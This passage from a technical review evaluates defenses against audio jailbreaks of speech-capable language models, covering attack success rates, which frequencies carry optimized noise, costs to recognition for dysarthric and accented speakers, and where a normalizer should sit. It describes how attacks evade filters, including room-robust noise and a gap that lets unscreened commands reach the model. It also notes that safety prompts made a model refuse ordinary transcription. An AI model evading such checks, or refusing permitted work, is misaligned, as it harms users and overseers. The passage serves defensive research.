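| All four | 41.6% | 25.4% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 14.6% |

These averages combine attacks on the sound with attacks on the wording, which hides the most useful result. The next table separates the attacks and averages over the four models. It also includes a defense that doesn't change the audio but adds two written examples of refusals to the prompt.

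| Attack | No defense | Gaussian noise | Smoothing | Downsampling | Refusal examples | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave | 53.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave-P | 68.5% | 22.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 27.7% | 7.8% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| PAIR-Audio | 39.1% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 35.9% | 24.7% | 26.3% |
| ICA | 18.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
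| PAP-Audio | 41.2% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

Adding Gaussian noise lowers the average success rate of the three attacks that use optimized noise from 50.4 to 17.6 percent. The average for the three attacks that use wording or context stays at about 33 percent. Smoothing and downsampling show the same split, as expected of processing that leaves the words intact.

The limit of these defenses is clearest with persuasively worded requests. Jin and colleagues tested 145 of them. Qwen2-Audio complied with 47.6 percent (69 requests) without a defense and 50.3 percent (73 requests) with Gaussian noise, a difference small enough to be chance. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the three audio defenses raised the rate from 77.9 percent to between 83.5 and 85.5 percent, or 8 to 11 more harmful answers.

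Gaussian noise also raised the success rate of ICA on Lyra-Base from 42.7 to 55.2 percent. ICA puts written examples in the prompt, and processing the audio can't remove them. The model may have relied on them more as the speech became harder to understand, although the paper doesn't test this.

No single audio defense worked best against every attack. Against the universal clip on Qwen2-Audio, downsampling cut the success rate from 54.3 to 8.6 percent, while smoothing only reduced it to 46.7 percent. On Qwen2.5-Omni, both methods cut the success rate of the same kind of attack to below 2 percent, while Gaussian noise left it at 17.4 percent. A filter chosen from results on one model could easily be the wrong choice for another.

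ALMGuard has the best overall average, but it had the advantage that Jin and colleagues trained its pattern on AdvWave, AdvWave-P and PAIR-Audio, using 50 of the 520 requests. It also generalized to the universal clip, which it hadn't been trained on. On Lyra-Base, however, plain Gaussian noise reduced AdvWave's success rate to 0.2 percent, while ALMGuard left it at 10.6 percent. ALMGuard was also much weaker against attacks that rely on wording, which may explain why it did so poorly in Liao and colleagues' tests, where most of the attacks were of that kind.

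The refusal examples did slightly better on average than Gaussian noise, at 21.6 percent compared with 25.4 percent. They did better against attacks that rely on wording and worse against optimized noise, so the two defenses might work well together. Jin and colleagues suggest combining methods but compare them separately.

### Why did LLaMA-Omni improve so little?

On LLaMA-Omni, the audio defenses lowered the average only from 48.2 percent to about 39 percent. All three lowered AdvWave and AdvWave-P from near 79 percent to between 53.5 and 56.5 percent. These similar results are odd because the defenses process audio in such different ways.

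One explanation is that the defenses removed most of the noise's effect, and LLaMA-Omni would have complied with about half of these requests anyway. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support, reporting that LLaMA-Omni complied with unattacked requests often enough to limit how much of an attack's effect could be measured.

Other results suggest a lower starting rate. Djanibekov and colleagues got no compliance from LLaMA-Omni on clean speech, though they used different requests and cruder scoring. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the universal clip succeeded on only 26.9 percent of requests without a defense, which is hard to reconcile with a starting rate near 50 percent. If the true starting rate is low, AdvWave's noise must be much more robust on LLaMA-Omni than on Qwen2-Audio, where Gaussian noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 86.4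 to 3.7 percent.

Testing unattacked requests would show which explanation is right, but the main comparison doesn't include them. If LLaMA-Omni already complies with half of these requests without an attack, it needs better safety training, which no filter can supply. If the noise survives the filter, a stronger filter might help.

### Which frequencies carry the attack?

Mild filters stop surprisingly many attacks. Downsampling to 14 kHz removes only the top eighth of the frequency range, yet it cut AdvWave's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 86.4 to 10.6 percent. This suggests the attack depends on faint, high-frequency detail that people barely need in order to understand speech.

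Chen and colleagues used AdvWave-P to test optimized noise on Qwen2-Audio. The model gave harmful answers to 4 of 520 requests in clean speech and to 399 (76.7 percent) with the noise. The noise therefore caused almost all of the successful attacks, so a normalizer has far more refusals to restore here than in most tests of edited speech.

They divided the attacker's noise into eight frequency bands, deleted one band at a time, and added the rest back to the original speech. Deleting the highest band, roughly 5.5 to 8 kHz, reduced the attack's success rate to 5.4 percent, so the attack at first seems to depend on that band.

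Further tests weakened that conclusion. The bands whose removal reduced the success rate most also contained most of the noise's energy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. When Chen and colleagues redrew the bands to have equal width or equal energy, deleting any one of them could sharply reduce the rate. In a smaller test on 50 requests, deleting a randomly placed block covering half the bands used in the analysis lowered the rate to an average of 1.5 percent.

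The noise seems to work as a whole pattern, and removing almost any large piece makes it ineffective. Making the entire pattern quieter had little effect, even when this removed as much energy as deleting a band. At low frequencies, removing one continuous band weakened the attacks more than removing the same amount of energy in scattered pieces. At high frequencies, both methods stopped nearly all the attacks.

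One result still suggests that noise at the top of the frequency range matters. When the researchers used 16 bands of equal energy, deleting only the noise between 7,520 and 7,960 Hz reduced the success rate to 10 percent. They treat this as unresolved because they didn't run a matched control with 16 bands.

This result doesn't yet justify building a filter. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the attacker's noise and left the speech alone, which a real defender can't do. Jin and colleagues' downsampling removed the same narrow range of frequencies from the whole recording, and AdvWave-P still succeeded on 34.8 percent of requests to Qwen2-Audio. Jin and colleagues' version of the attack may have been harder to disrupt, because it could change each sample by up to 3 percent of full scale, versus 1 percent in Chen and colleagues' version. The two studies also used different judges.

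A pilot by Chen and colleagues on 20 requests suggests that the attack depends more on having a broad range of frequencies than on any particular one. They computed new attacks while restricting which frequencies the noise could use. Between 0 and 40 percent succeeded when the noise was confined to one or two bands, compared with an average of 86 percent when it could use a random half of the spectrum, scattered across all frequencies. The figures are rough because the sample is so small, but they give little reason to expect that blocking one fixed band would stop the attack.

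### Noise made to survive a room

Attacks computed for one exact recording break most easily. Some attackers want to play their noise through a loudspeaker, which changes it a great deal: echoes overlap, other sounds mix in, and the loudspeaker and microphone favor some frequencies. Noise that still works after these changes is likely to survive a mild filter too.

*AudioJailbreak* shows how much this preparation matters. Its attack program simulates room echoes while computing the noise, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact waveform. In a real room, with the phone two meters from the loudspeaker, the attack succeeded on 88 percent of requests to Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio. An older attack without this preparation fell to zero, so the room acted as an effective normalizer only against the older attack.

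The study also tested an attacker who can't control the request but plays a sound just after someone else finishes speaking. The sound is meant to make the model answer a harmless question with a fixed, rude reply. Across eight models, single attempts succeeded 66 to 84 percent of the time at one meter and 22 to 44 percent at three meters.

*AudioJailbreak* tested AAC compression, MP3 compression and added white noise as defenses. All three made attacks less successful when the attacker controlled the whole request, and white noise helped most. More than 20 percent of the attacks still worked by the more lenient of the study's two measures. Without a defense, at least 46 percent had worked on every model tested. The study concludes that the defenses had limited effect, especially against an attacker who adds sound after another person's request.

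The optimized noise in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* contains no spoken request. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland computed two- and four-second clips that made Qwen2-Audio produce a chosen phrase, such as a command to delete calendar events. When they fed the clips directly to the model, all 12 combinations of phrase, length and loudness succeeded every time. To prepare clips for playback in a room, they shifted the noise in time, added random noise and masked parts of the spectrum during optimization.

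Against this attack, a normalizer would have to keep the model from receiving a command that nobody spoke. Restoring refusals is the wrong goal, because deleting a calendar event is a normal request to an assistant. Noise flooding looks poorly suited to blocking the command, since the attacker has already prepared the clip to withstand random noise. Re-synthesis from a transcript might work better, as long as the speech recognizer doesn't transcribe the clip as the same command.

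## What does normalization cost in understanding?

In several recent tests, speech recognizers made more mistakes after noise reduction than before it. A normalizer that reduces noise may therefore make honest users' speech harder for the model to understand, even if it stops attacks.

### Cleaner audio, more errors

In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of speech a medical transcription service receives. Employees of EkaCare, the Indian health technology company where the researchers work, acted out consultations, mostly in English. The researchers took 500 of these recordings and added hospital background noise, short noises such as beeps and slamming doors, or white noise, each at three levels, which made ten conditions including the unaltered recordings.

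Each recording was transcribed twice, once in its original form and once after processing by MetricGAN+, a neural noise suppressor trained to raise automatic scores of listening quality.

Two of the four tested systems closely resemble the models a normalizer would protect. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 takes audio directly, and EkaCare's Parrotlet-a connects Whisper's encoder to a language model through a projector. The other two are the speech recognizers Whisper Large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet. The table shows each system's semantic word error rate before and after noise reduction. This metric treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same.

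| Added noise | Whisper | Parakeet | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Parrotlet-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital background, 10 dB below speech | 8.8 → 25.8% | 10.9 → 16.8% | 7.3 → 12.3% | 4.2 → 9.2% |
| Short noises, 10 dB below speech | 8.0 → 17.7% | 10.1 → 13.3% | 6.4 → 9.5% | 3.5 → 6.9% |
| White noise, strongest level | 16.2 → 51.1% | 15.6 → 27.5% | 11.2 → 57.8% | 7.7 → 22.5% |

Noise reduction increased errors in all 40 combinations of system and condition. The median increase was 3.3 percentage points, and the white noise results raised the average to 7.8. Gemini's jump from 11 to 58 percent is the most dramatic result but not typical. Chondhekar and colleagues tested only one denoiser, MetricGAN+, so the jump may mostly reflect how badly it handles strong white noise.

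MetricGAN+ raised the error rate even on recordings with no added noise, by 1.3 to 3.2 points. This increase is smaller, but it matters more for a defense that processes every request, because users in quiet rooms would also get more errors.

Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) found the same pattern in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* with a very different tool, SAM-Audio, a large generative model that extracts whatever sound a text prompt describes, in this case speech. They ran it on 929 noisy clips from Bengali YouTube videos and 824 noisy English recordings, then transcribed the results with five sizes of Whisper. SAM-Audio brought the English recordings closer to the clean originals, by an average of 3.7 decibels on a standard measure of signal quality, but transcription errors rose for every size of Whisper in both languages.

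Some of these comparisons show little about the effect of normalization because Whisper was already failing on the unprocessed audio. Word error rate can exceed 100 percent when a recognizer adds many words nobody spoke, and four of the five Whisper models exceeded it on the unprocessed Bengali clips. Whisper large-v3 also had an error rate of 119 percent on the unprocessed English recordings, compared with 16 percent for the tiny model, which suggests a problem with the setup. The useful results come from the models that worked before normalization. Normalization raised large-v3's error rate on Bengali from 66 to 77 percent. On English, it raised the base model's error rate from 10.5 to 21.7 percent and those of the tiny and medium models by about 9 to 11 points each.

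### Why does noise reduction hurt?

Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations but don't test either. One is that developers trained these systems on huge amounts of noisy speech, so the systems already cope with noise and removing it helps little. The other is that denoisers leave artifacts, such as smeared consonants and sudden gaps, that the systems rarely met in training. The first explanation can explain why denoising wouldn't reduce errors, but not why it would increase them.

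In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) ran 30 noisy English recordings through five neural denoisers. They gave the same processed audio to several speech recognizers and to 20 listeners, who typed out what they heard. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the word error rate, with negative values counted as zero.

| Listener or recognizer | Noisy speech | Best of five denoisers | Worst of five denoisers |
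|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec2 | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Human listeners | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

All five denoisers helped QuartzNet, a small recognizer that copes badly with noise, and four of the five helped wav2vec2. All five made speech harder to understand for Whisper Large v3 Turbo, Parakeet and the human listeners. The benefit of noise reduction therefore outweighs the harm only for a recognizer that struggles with noise. Because people were affected too, and not just machines with unusual training, the results suggest that the processing damages the speech itself.

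Sound quality predicted this damage poorly. A diffusion-based denoiser called SGMSE+ scored highest on an automatic measure of listening quality, but human listeners identified the fewest words correctly in its output.

An earlier experiment measured the two effects separately. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, split the output ŝ of a denoiser into three parts:

ŝ = speech + leftover noise + artifacts

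Artifacts are the part of the processed audio that no mixture of the original speech and noise could produce. The researchers had the original speech and noise, so they could calculate each part, make it stronger or weaker, and transcribe the result with an older type of recognizer trained on noisy, echoing speech. Changing the amount of leftover noise had little effect, as the first explanation predicts. Reducing the artifacts cut errors sharply, as the second predicts. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, using overlapping speakers and other recognition systems.

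Both papers recommend a simple repair, which is to mix some of the original recording y back into the output:

repaired output = ŝ + ω·y

Adding the original recording, y, to the denoised one makes the artifacts a smaller share of the total, because y contains speech and noise but no artifacts. In the tests by Iwamoto and colleagues, this mixture gave fewer errors than either the noisy or the denoised recording alone. The method is a poor fit for a defense because y also contains the attack, and a larger ω brings back more of the optimized noise or the scream. If the normalizer has also changed the speaking rate, the two recordings no longer line up, and the mixture will sound like two people talking out of step.

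Ochiai and colleagues also trained a denoiser to avoid artifacts, even though this left more noise behind. That tradeoff is sensible for transcription, but it may not suit a defender who wants to remove an optimized perturbation.

Noise reduction does sometimes help. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which a denoiser cut word errors by more than 30 percent in relative terms on a standard test of noisy speech. They also cite gains from retraining a recognizer along with its denoiser. Developers could likewise retrain a normalizer and an audio model together if they control both, but not if they buy access to a closed model.

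### The cost of the tested defenses

Two of the studies of optimized noise also measured how their defenses affect harmless speech. Djanibekov and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio transcribe LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and answer questions about varied recordings. An automatic judge rated the answers from 1 to 10. LibriSpeech divides its speakers into a "clean" group, whose speech an early recognizer transcribed well, and an "other" group, whose speech it transcribed less well.

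| Defense on Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, easier speakers | Word error rate, harder speakers | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Noise reduction | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |
| White noise, weakest | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| White noise, medium | 15.6% | 40.6% | 5.47 |
| White noise, strongest | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.2% | 5.9% | 6.80 |

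Noise reduction harmed understanding much less than white noise did, and it had also stopped slightly more of the optimized attacks. It added less than one point to the error rate for the easier speakers. At its strongest, white noise made the model get more than half the words wrong for the harder speakers. These losses are in addition to the false refusals that Qian and Li reported for noise flooding. Patching barely reduced understanding.

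Jin and colleagues ran similar tests on 500 LibriSpeech clips and 800 spoken questions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Without a defense, Qwen2-Audio's error rate was 6.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent in the other study, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Defense | Qwen2-Audio word error rate | Qwen2-Audio answer score | Lyra-Base word error rate | Lyra-Base answer score |
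|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 6.25 | 9.0% | 2.81 |
| Downsampling to 14 kHz and back | 7.9% | 5.85 | 9.1% | 2.83 |
| Local smoothing | 8.7% | 5.55 | 9.2% | 2.81 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 5.65 | 11.0% | 2.86 |
| ALMGuard | 8.7% | 5.69 | 7.9% | 2.96 |
| Two written refusal examples | 15.8% | 6.16 | 9.2% | 2.82 |

Downsampling reduced understanding the least of the three simple audio defenses. It raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate by one point and lowered its answer score by 0.4 points. Gaussian noise nearly doubled the error rate. Lyra-Base's answer scores hardly changed, but they started so low that they had little room to fall.

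Defenses that don't change the audio can also interfere with harmless tasks. Giving Qwen2-Audio written examples of refusals more than doubled its transcription error rate, and a prompt reminding it to be responsible raised the rate to 33.1 percent. Jin and colleagues suspect that these prompts made the model refuse to transcribe ordinary speech. The prompts had a much smaller effect on the spoken questions.

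The loss in understanding from noise reduction and downsampling may be larger outside audiobooks, whose readers speak carefully in quiet rooms. Noise reduction did far more harm to the recordings that EkaCare mixed with hospital noise. These tests also cover only filters and added noise, so they don't measure the loss from changing the rate and pitch or rebuilding the voice.

### Who pays?

Average error rates hide large differences between speakers. In Djanibekov and colleagues' results, the weakest white noise added 4.6 points to the error rate for the easier LibriSpeech speakers and 16 points for the harder ones. Most systems already understand the harder speakers less well, so the defense widens an existing gap.

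The gap is much wider for people with dysarthria, whose weak or poorly controlled muscles make their speech slow and imprecise. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (De Groot, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of noise reduction on two collections of dysarthric speech, UASpeech and TORGO. One, Noisereduce, is a conventional filter, apparently the same program that Djanibekov and colleagues used as a defense. The other two, StoRM and SGMSE, are diffusion models, which the researchers hoped would make dysarthric speech more like typical speech, much as a normalizer would.

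The table gives Whisper-Turbo's character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained Whisper further on speech from the same collection, processed the same way as the test recordings.

| Speech | Whisper | Original | Noisereduce | StoRM | SGMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthric, single words (UASpeech) | as released | 165.2% | 104.5% | 115.2% | 133.6% |
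| Dysarthric, single words (TORGO) | as released | 85.6% | 77.2% | 89.7% | 83.1% |
| Dysarthric, sentences (TORGO) | as released | 22.7% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| Typical, sentences (TORGO) | as released | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Dysarthric, all (UASpeech) | fine-tuned | 43.0% | 43.6% | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| Dysarthric, all (TORGO) | fine-tuned | 19.3% | 20.1% | 23.4% | 19.9% |

Before fine-tuning, noise reduction mostly helped with single words, although an error rate above 100 percent is useless even after a large improvement. It greatly increased errors on sentences, which is mostly how people speak to assistants. Noisereduce added 15.5 points to the error rate for dysarthric speakers but only 0.1 for typical speakers reading sentences from the same collection, so a developer who tested it only on typical speech would miss the problem.

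Fine-tuning removed the benefit for single words, since the original recordings then gave the lowest overall error rate in both collections. There were exceptions among the people easiest to understand, such as the mildest cases in TORGO, for whom SGMSE lowered the error rate from 5.9 to 5.3 percent.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the harm. Processing raised the overall TORGO error rate by 9 to 14 points before fine-tuning, but by only 0.6 to 4 points afterwards. This suggests that much of the harm came from Whisper's lack of training on processed speech, which a developer can correct by fine-tuning it on the normalizer's output. For the most severely affected speakers, however, the original recordings still worked best.

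Accents pose a similar risk, although the evidence is less direct. Chondhekar and colleagues cite a finding from research on a system called DENOASR that noise reduction can introduce or increase demographic bias in speech recognition. To build the safety benchmark *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) synthesized speech in many accents and discarded any clip for which Whisper's word error rate exceeded 5 percent. This removed 9.2 percent of clips in African English and 6.8 percent in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent across several varieties of Chinese. The comparison mixes two languages, and the synthesizer may have produced some accents badly. But the same kind of recognition errors would affect any normalizer that relies on a transcript.

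A strict normalizer alters naturally high or fast voices, and a child's voice can be further still from its target. Bringing a child who speaks at 300 Hz down to 120 Hz takes a very large shift:

12 · log₂(120/300) = −15.9 semitones

Lowering a voice to 40% of its original pitch is about twice the largest uniform pitch shift in Jailbreak-AudioBench. If the software shifts the formants by the same ratio, a resonance at 1,000 Hz moves to 400 Hz, far enough to make one vowel sound like another. Normalizing speech to four syllables per second would double the speed of a dysarthric speaker who produces two, shortening consonants that are already hard to recognize.

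Any strict normalizer makes its biggest changes to the voices furthest from its target. It is therefore most likely to damage the speech of legitimate users whom recognizers already transcribe poorly.

### When the safe answer depends on the voice

A normalizer can preserve every word and still remove information the model needs, such as cues to the speaker's age. A careful assistant would suggest finding an adult if a child asked how to make holes in a wall with a power drill, but it should simply explain if an adult asked. Because the words are the same, the model can only distinguish the two cases by voice.

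Wang and colleagues built VoxSafeBench partly to test such cases, in English and Chinese. They checked that every request was harmless on its own, then changed the speaker, the way they spoke or the background sound. For example, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away, or someone who sounds angry asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife. In the privacy tests, someone asks about a sensitive subject while other people talk nearby. They also told every model that the right answer might depend on the sound as well as the words.

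The table shows how often models mentioned the relevant sound and then either warned the user or declined. The last column shows the best result from three text models that received the same information in writing, such as "The speaker is a child".

| What the audio reveals | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini-3-Pro | Text model, told in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child is speaking | 0.0% | 0.5% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
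| The speaker is angry | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| The speaker's words are slurred | 2.7% | 12.6% | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| A child is in the background | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Other people are within earshot | 8.3% | 14.3% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

Most of the speech was synthetic, but recordings by three adults gave similar results for the cues they covered, including anger and a child in the background. The differences were at most 3.2 points.

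Wang and colleagues didn't test a normalizer, but their scores can be used to estimate the largest loss one could cause. An answer counted only if it mentioned the sound being tested, so removing that sound should lower the score to about zero. Gemini-3-Pro would lose 76 points on slurred speech and 94 on nearby listeners. GPT-4o-Audio would lose almost nothing because it already ignored these sounds.

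The information is still worth keeping, even though the loss is small. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, it answered correctly 90 percent of the time, but it used that information in only 0.5 percent of its responses. Better training could close this gap, but not if a normalizer has already made the child sound like an adult. Anger is a harder case. Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately only 32 percent of the time even when the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was agitated, so detecting anger better would solve only part of the problem.

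Different kinds of processing remove different warnings. Noise suppression is most likely to remove the voices of bystanders and the child in the background. A large pitch shift or a new voice can hide a child's age, and flattened voice conversion can hide slurring and anger. A transcript removes all of these warnings unless the software adds labels. A person in real danger may speak with the same panicked delivery that jailbroke Qwen2-Audio in Qian and Li's study, and a normalizer cannot remove the panic from attacks while keeping it in emergencies.

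Hiding the voice can also protect people. VoxSafeBench includes fairness tests in which two speakers read the same job qualifications and the model picks the more suitable one. Qwen3-Omni picked the male voice for chief architect whichever speaker went first. If a normalizer gave both speakers the same voice, the model would have no basis for that choice. Normalization would also make it harder for a model to guess someone's income from their voice. Gemini-3-Flash guessed correctly 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance.

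Converting every speaker to one standard voice would also defeat protections that depend on recognizing a voice. Another VoxSafeBench test measures whether a model will reveal a secret to its owner but keep it from an impostor. Gemini-3-Pro made the right decision 77.2 percent of the time in English, but it would have to guess if both speakers sounded the same.

One way to address these losses is to normalize only the copy of the recording that goes to the safety check and give the model the original. The model would still receive the child's voice, the slurring and the bystanders' voices, and normalization wouldn't add errors to its transcription of a dysarthric speaker. But the safety check would still receive the damaged copy, so it might block harmless requests from the people whose speech normalization distorts most.

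## Where should the normalizer sit, and how much delay does it add?

A voice assistant with a separate safety check sends each recording to both the model that answers and the classifier that decides whether to block. A developer can put the normalizer in front of the model, the classifier or both, or can make several processed copies of the recording and compare the answers.

The normalizer's position affects how long the user waits. Let N be the time the normalizer takes, C the time the safety check takes and M the time the model needs to begin its answer. Suppose the check runs alongside the model, and the system holds the answer back until the check finishes. The last column assumes that N is 500 ms, C is 136 ms and M is 800 ms.

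| Audio that goes through the normalizer | Wait before the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's copy | max(N + M, C) | 1,300 ms |
| The safety check's copy | max(M, N + C) | 800 ms |
| Both copies | N + max(M, C) | 1,300 ms |

Normalizing the check's copy adds nothing in this example, because the check finishes before the model is ready to speak.

### Normalizing only the model's copy

With this placement, the model receives speech closer to the kind it learned to refuse, so it can start refusing again. Normalization also makes the speech harder for the model to understand, which makes its answers worse, and the safety check still has to handle the scream.

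The larger risk is that the model receives words that the safety check never screened. Suppose the normalizer transcribes the speech and reads the transcript aloud, and noise optimized by an attacker has inserted a harmful command into the transcript. The safety check approves the original recording, in which a person says something innocent, but the model receives the harmful command. Screening the normalizer's output or the model's answer too would reduce this risk.

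### Normalizing only the safety check's copy

This placement leaves the model's audio intact and keeps misleading delivery from affecting the check. That protection would help an audio classifier like VoiceShield, which mostly missed attacks in varied deliveries and languages. But this placement can't restore the model's own refusals, so the defense depends entirely on the check recognizing the words as harmful.

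Normalizing only the check's copy of the audio works much better against edited speech than against optimized noise. A sped-up request contains the same words in both copies, so a check that flags the normalized copy has flagged the same request the model receives. Optimized noise can carry a command that nobody spoke. If the normalizer removes that noise from the check's copy, the check receives an innocent question and approves it, while the model receives the command.

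Some commercial systems already have a similar split. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice applications, the voice model takes the user's audio directly while a separate speech recognizer transcribes it. OpenAI's documentation warns that the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and calls it a rough guide. A safety check that reads only this transcript in effect checks a normalized copy of the speech.

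GPT-Live, the voice system OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate user and assistant turns, so a server infers them from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message is provisional because its text can change as more speech arrives. Acting on it early risks an error, but waiting delays everything that depends on it. Uberti and Malkani don't specify which safety checks use these transcripts.

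A live system can also start answering before the check finishes. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. With this design, a normalizer that delays the check by half a second lets through one or two extra words instead of adding silence, since an assistant speaking at 150 words per minute says 2.5 words per second. Placed in front of the model, the same normalizer would delay every answer by half a second.

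### Giving both the same normalized audio

If the model and the check receive the same normalized recording, the check screens exactly what the model will answer. This closes the gap an attacker could use in either of the previous arrangements. But both now depend on the same normalizer. If it drops the key word from a harmful request, neither can recover it, and if it garbles a dysarthric speaker's question, both may misjudge it.

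Checks that use delivery as a warning sign, such as Pro-Guard, would still need the original recording.

Developers who use a closed model through an API may only be able to normalize audio before sending it, so the provider's own checks presumably receive the same normalized audio as the model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers*, reports that OpenAI's classifiers monitor Realtime API sessions and can halt some conversations, and that developers can add their own guardrails. A developer who wants to normalize the audio for a safety check but send the model the original would therefore have to run a separate check.

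### Several copies and a vote

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defense that runs the model ten times, once on the original input and once on each of nine copies with different random noise. A small language model called RoBERTa turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings should lie close together. A clustering program then splits the ten vectors into two groups, and SmoothGuard returns the answer nearest the center of the larger group.

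The idea is that noise disrupts the attack in most copies, so the harmful answers end up in the minority. If each copy independently draws a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of a harmful majority is

P(6 or more of 10) = Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of ten. When p is 30 percent, the chance of a harmful majority is only 4.7 percent. When p is 70 percent, it is 85 percent. Voting therefore helps when the noise has already stopped the attack in most copies, and makes things worse when it hasn't.

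When the attack is edited speech, the copies are unlikely to be independent, because faint noise leaves a panicked voice panicked in all ten, and the model may give ten harmful answers. Normalizing each copy differently (slowing one, lowering the pitch of another, rereading a third in a new voice) would vary the delivery, but Su and colleagues vary only the noise. WaveGuard uses a similar method that takes less computation, comparing transcripts of the audio before and after processing.

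SmoothGuard is designed for images and audio, but its paper tests it only on images and leaves audio benchmarks to future work. The attack paired a single optimized image with harmful written requests. Across seven categories of harm, the defense cut the average attack success rate from 41.4 to 23.5 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5 to 1.8 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two open image-and-text models. On harmless questions about images, accuracy fell modestly for LLaVA and rose slightly for Qwen. The main evidence for how well the method works on speech is Qian and Li's small pilot of an adapted version.

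A stricter rule would refuse a request if any copy of it is refused. This would stop more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests. If each copy of a harmless request has a 5 percent chance of being refused, and the refusals are independent, ten copies raise the chance to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Voting on ten answers also takes about ten times the computing of producing one, even if the copies run in parallel and add little waiting time. The vote needs finished answers, or at least long openings, so the assistant can't start speaking as soon as it has its first words. Voting is harder still with GPT-Live, because there is no fixed point at which an answer is complete, and the ten copies' conversations could soon diverge.

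### Measured delays

Most published timings for these defenses come from two studies of open models. Qian and Li timed five defenses on Qwen2-Audio. Feng and colleagues timed VoiceShield with ten models and separately timed the speech synthesis that prepared their requests.

| Step | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Noise flooding | 50 ms | Qian and Li |
| VoiceShield, a safety check | 136 ms | Feng and colleagues |
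| Pro-Guard-Lite | 180 ms | Qian and Li |
| Pro-Guard-Full | 280 ms | Qian and Li |
| Synthesizing a short spoken request | 307 ms | Feng and colleagues |
| Immune, adapted to audio | 350 ms | Qian and Li |
| SmoothGuard, adapted to audio | 420 ms | Qian and Li |

Qian and Li don't name their hardware or say how many copies SmoothGuard made. The 50 milliseconds for noise flooding is surprisingly long. Adding random numbers to four seconds of 16 kHz audio takes 64,000 additions, which an ordinary processor can do in a millisecond or two, so the figure may include other work, such as loading the file. The 420 milliseconds for SmoothGuard is presumably the time added to a normal answer, with the copies running in parallel.

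Feng and colleagues caution that their timings depend on their hardware and settings, such as how many requests run at once. They placed VoiceShield in front of the model, so the system ran the check first and called the model only if the request passed. This sometimes saved time. On harmful and harmless requests that every model refused, VoiceShield blocked 46 percent and returned a fixed refusal without running the model. Leaving out the time spent judging answers for the study, the average wait fell from 2.15 seconds to

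0.136 + 0.54 × 2.149 = 1.30 seconds

Requests that pass the check don't get this benefit, so honest users mostly just wait the extra 0.136 seconds.

A normalizer that transcribes speech and reads the transcript aloud adds more delay than the synthesis time alone, because transcription also takes time. Longer requests also take longer to synthesize: the wordier jailbreak scripts in the same study took 4.1 to 5.3 seconds. A system that streams the speech as it generates it could start sooner, but a turn-based model would still have to wait for the speech to end before responding.

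How much these delays matter depends on the system. The ten open models took an average of 2.3 seconds to produce a complete answer to an unedited harmful request, and 5.4 seconds for the requests they all answered, so another 420 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable. Uberti and Malkani describe GPT-Live's responsiveness only as "sub-second". If an assistant aims to reply within a second, 420 milliseconds takes up nearly half of that time, while 50 milliseconds would probably go unnoticed.

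### Delays that faster hardware can't remove

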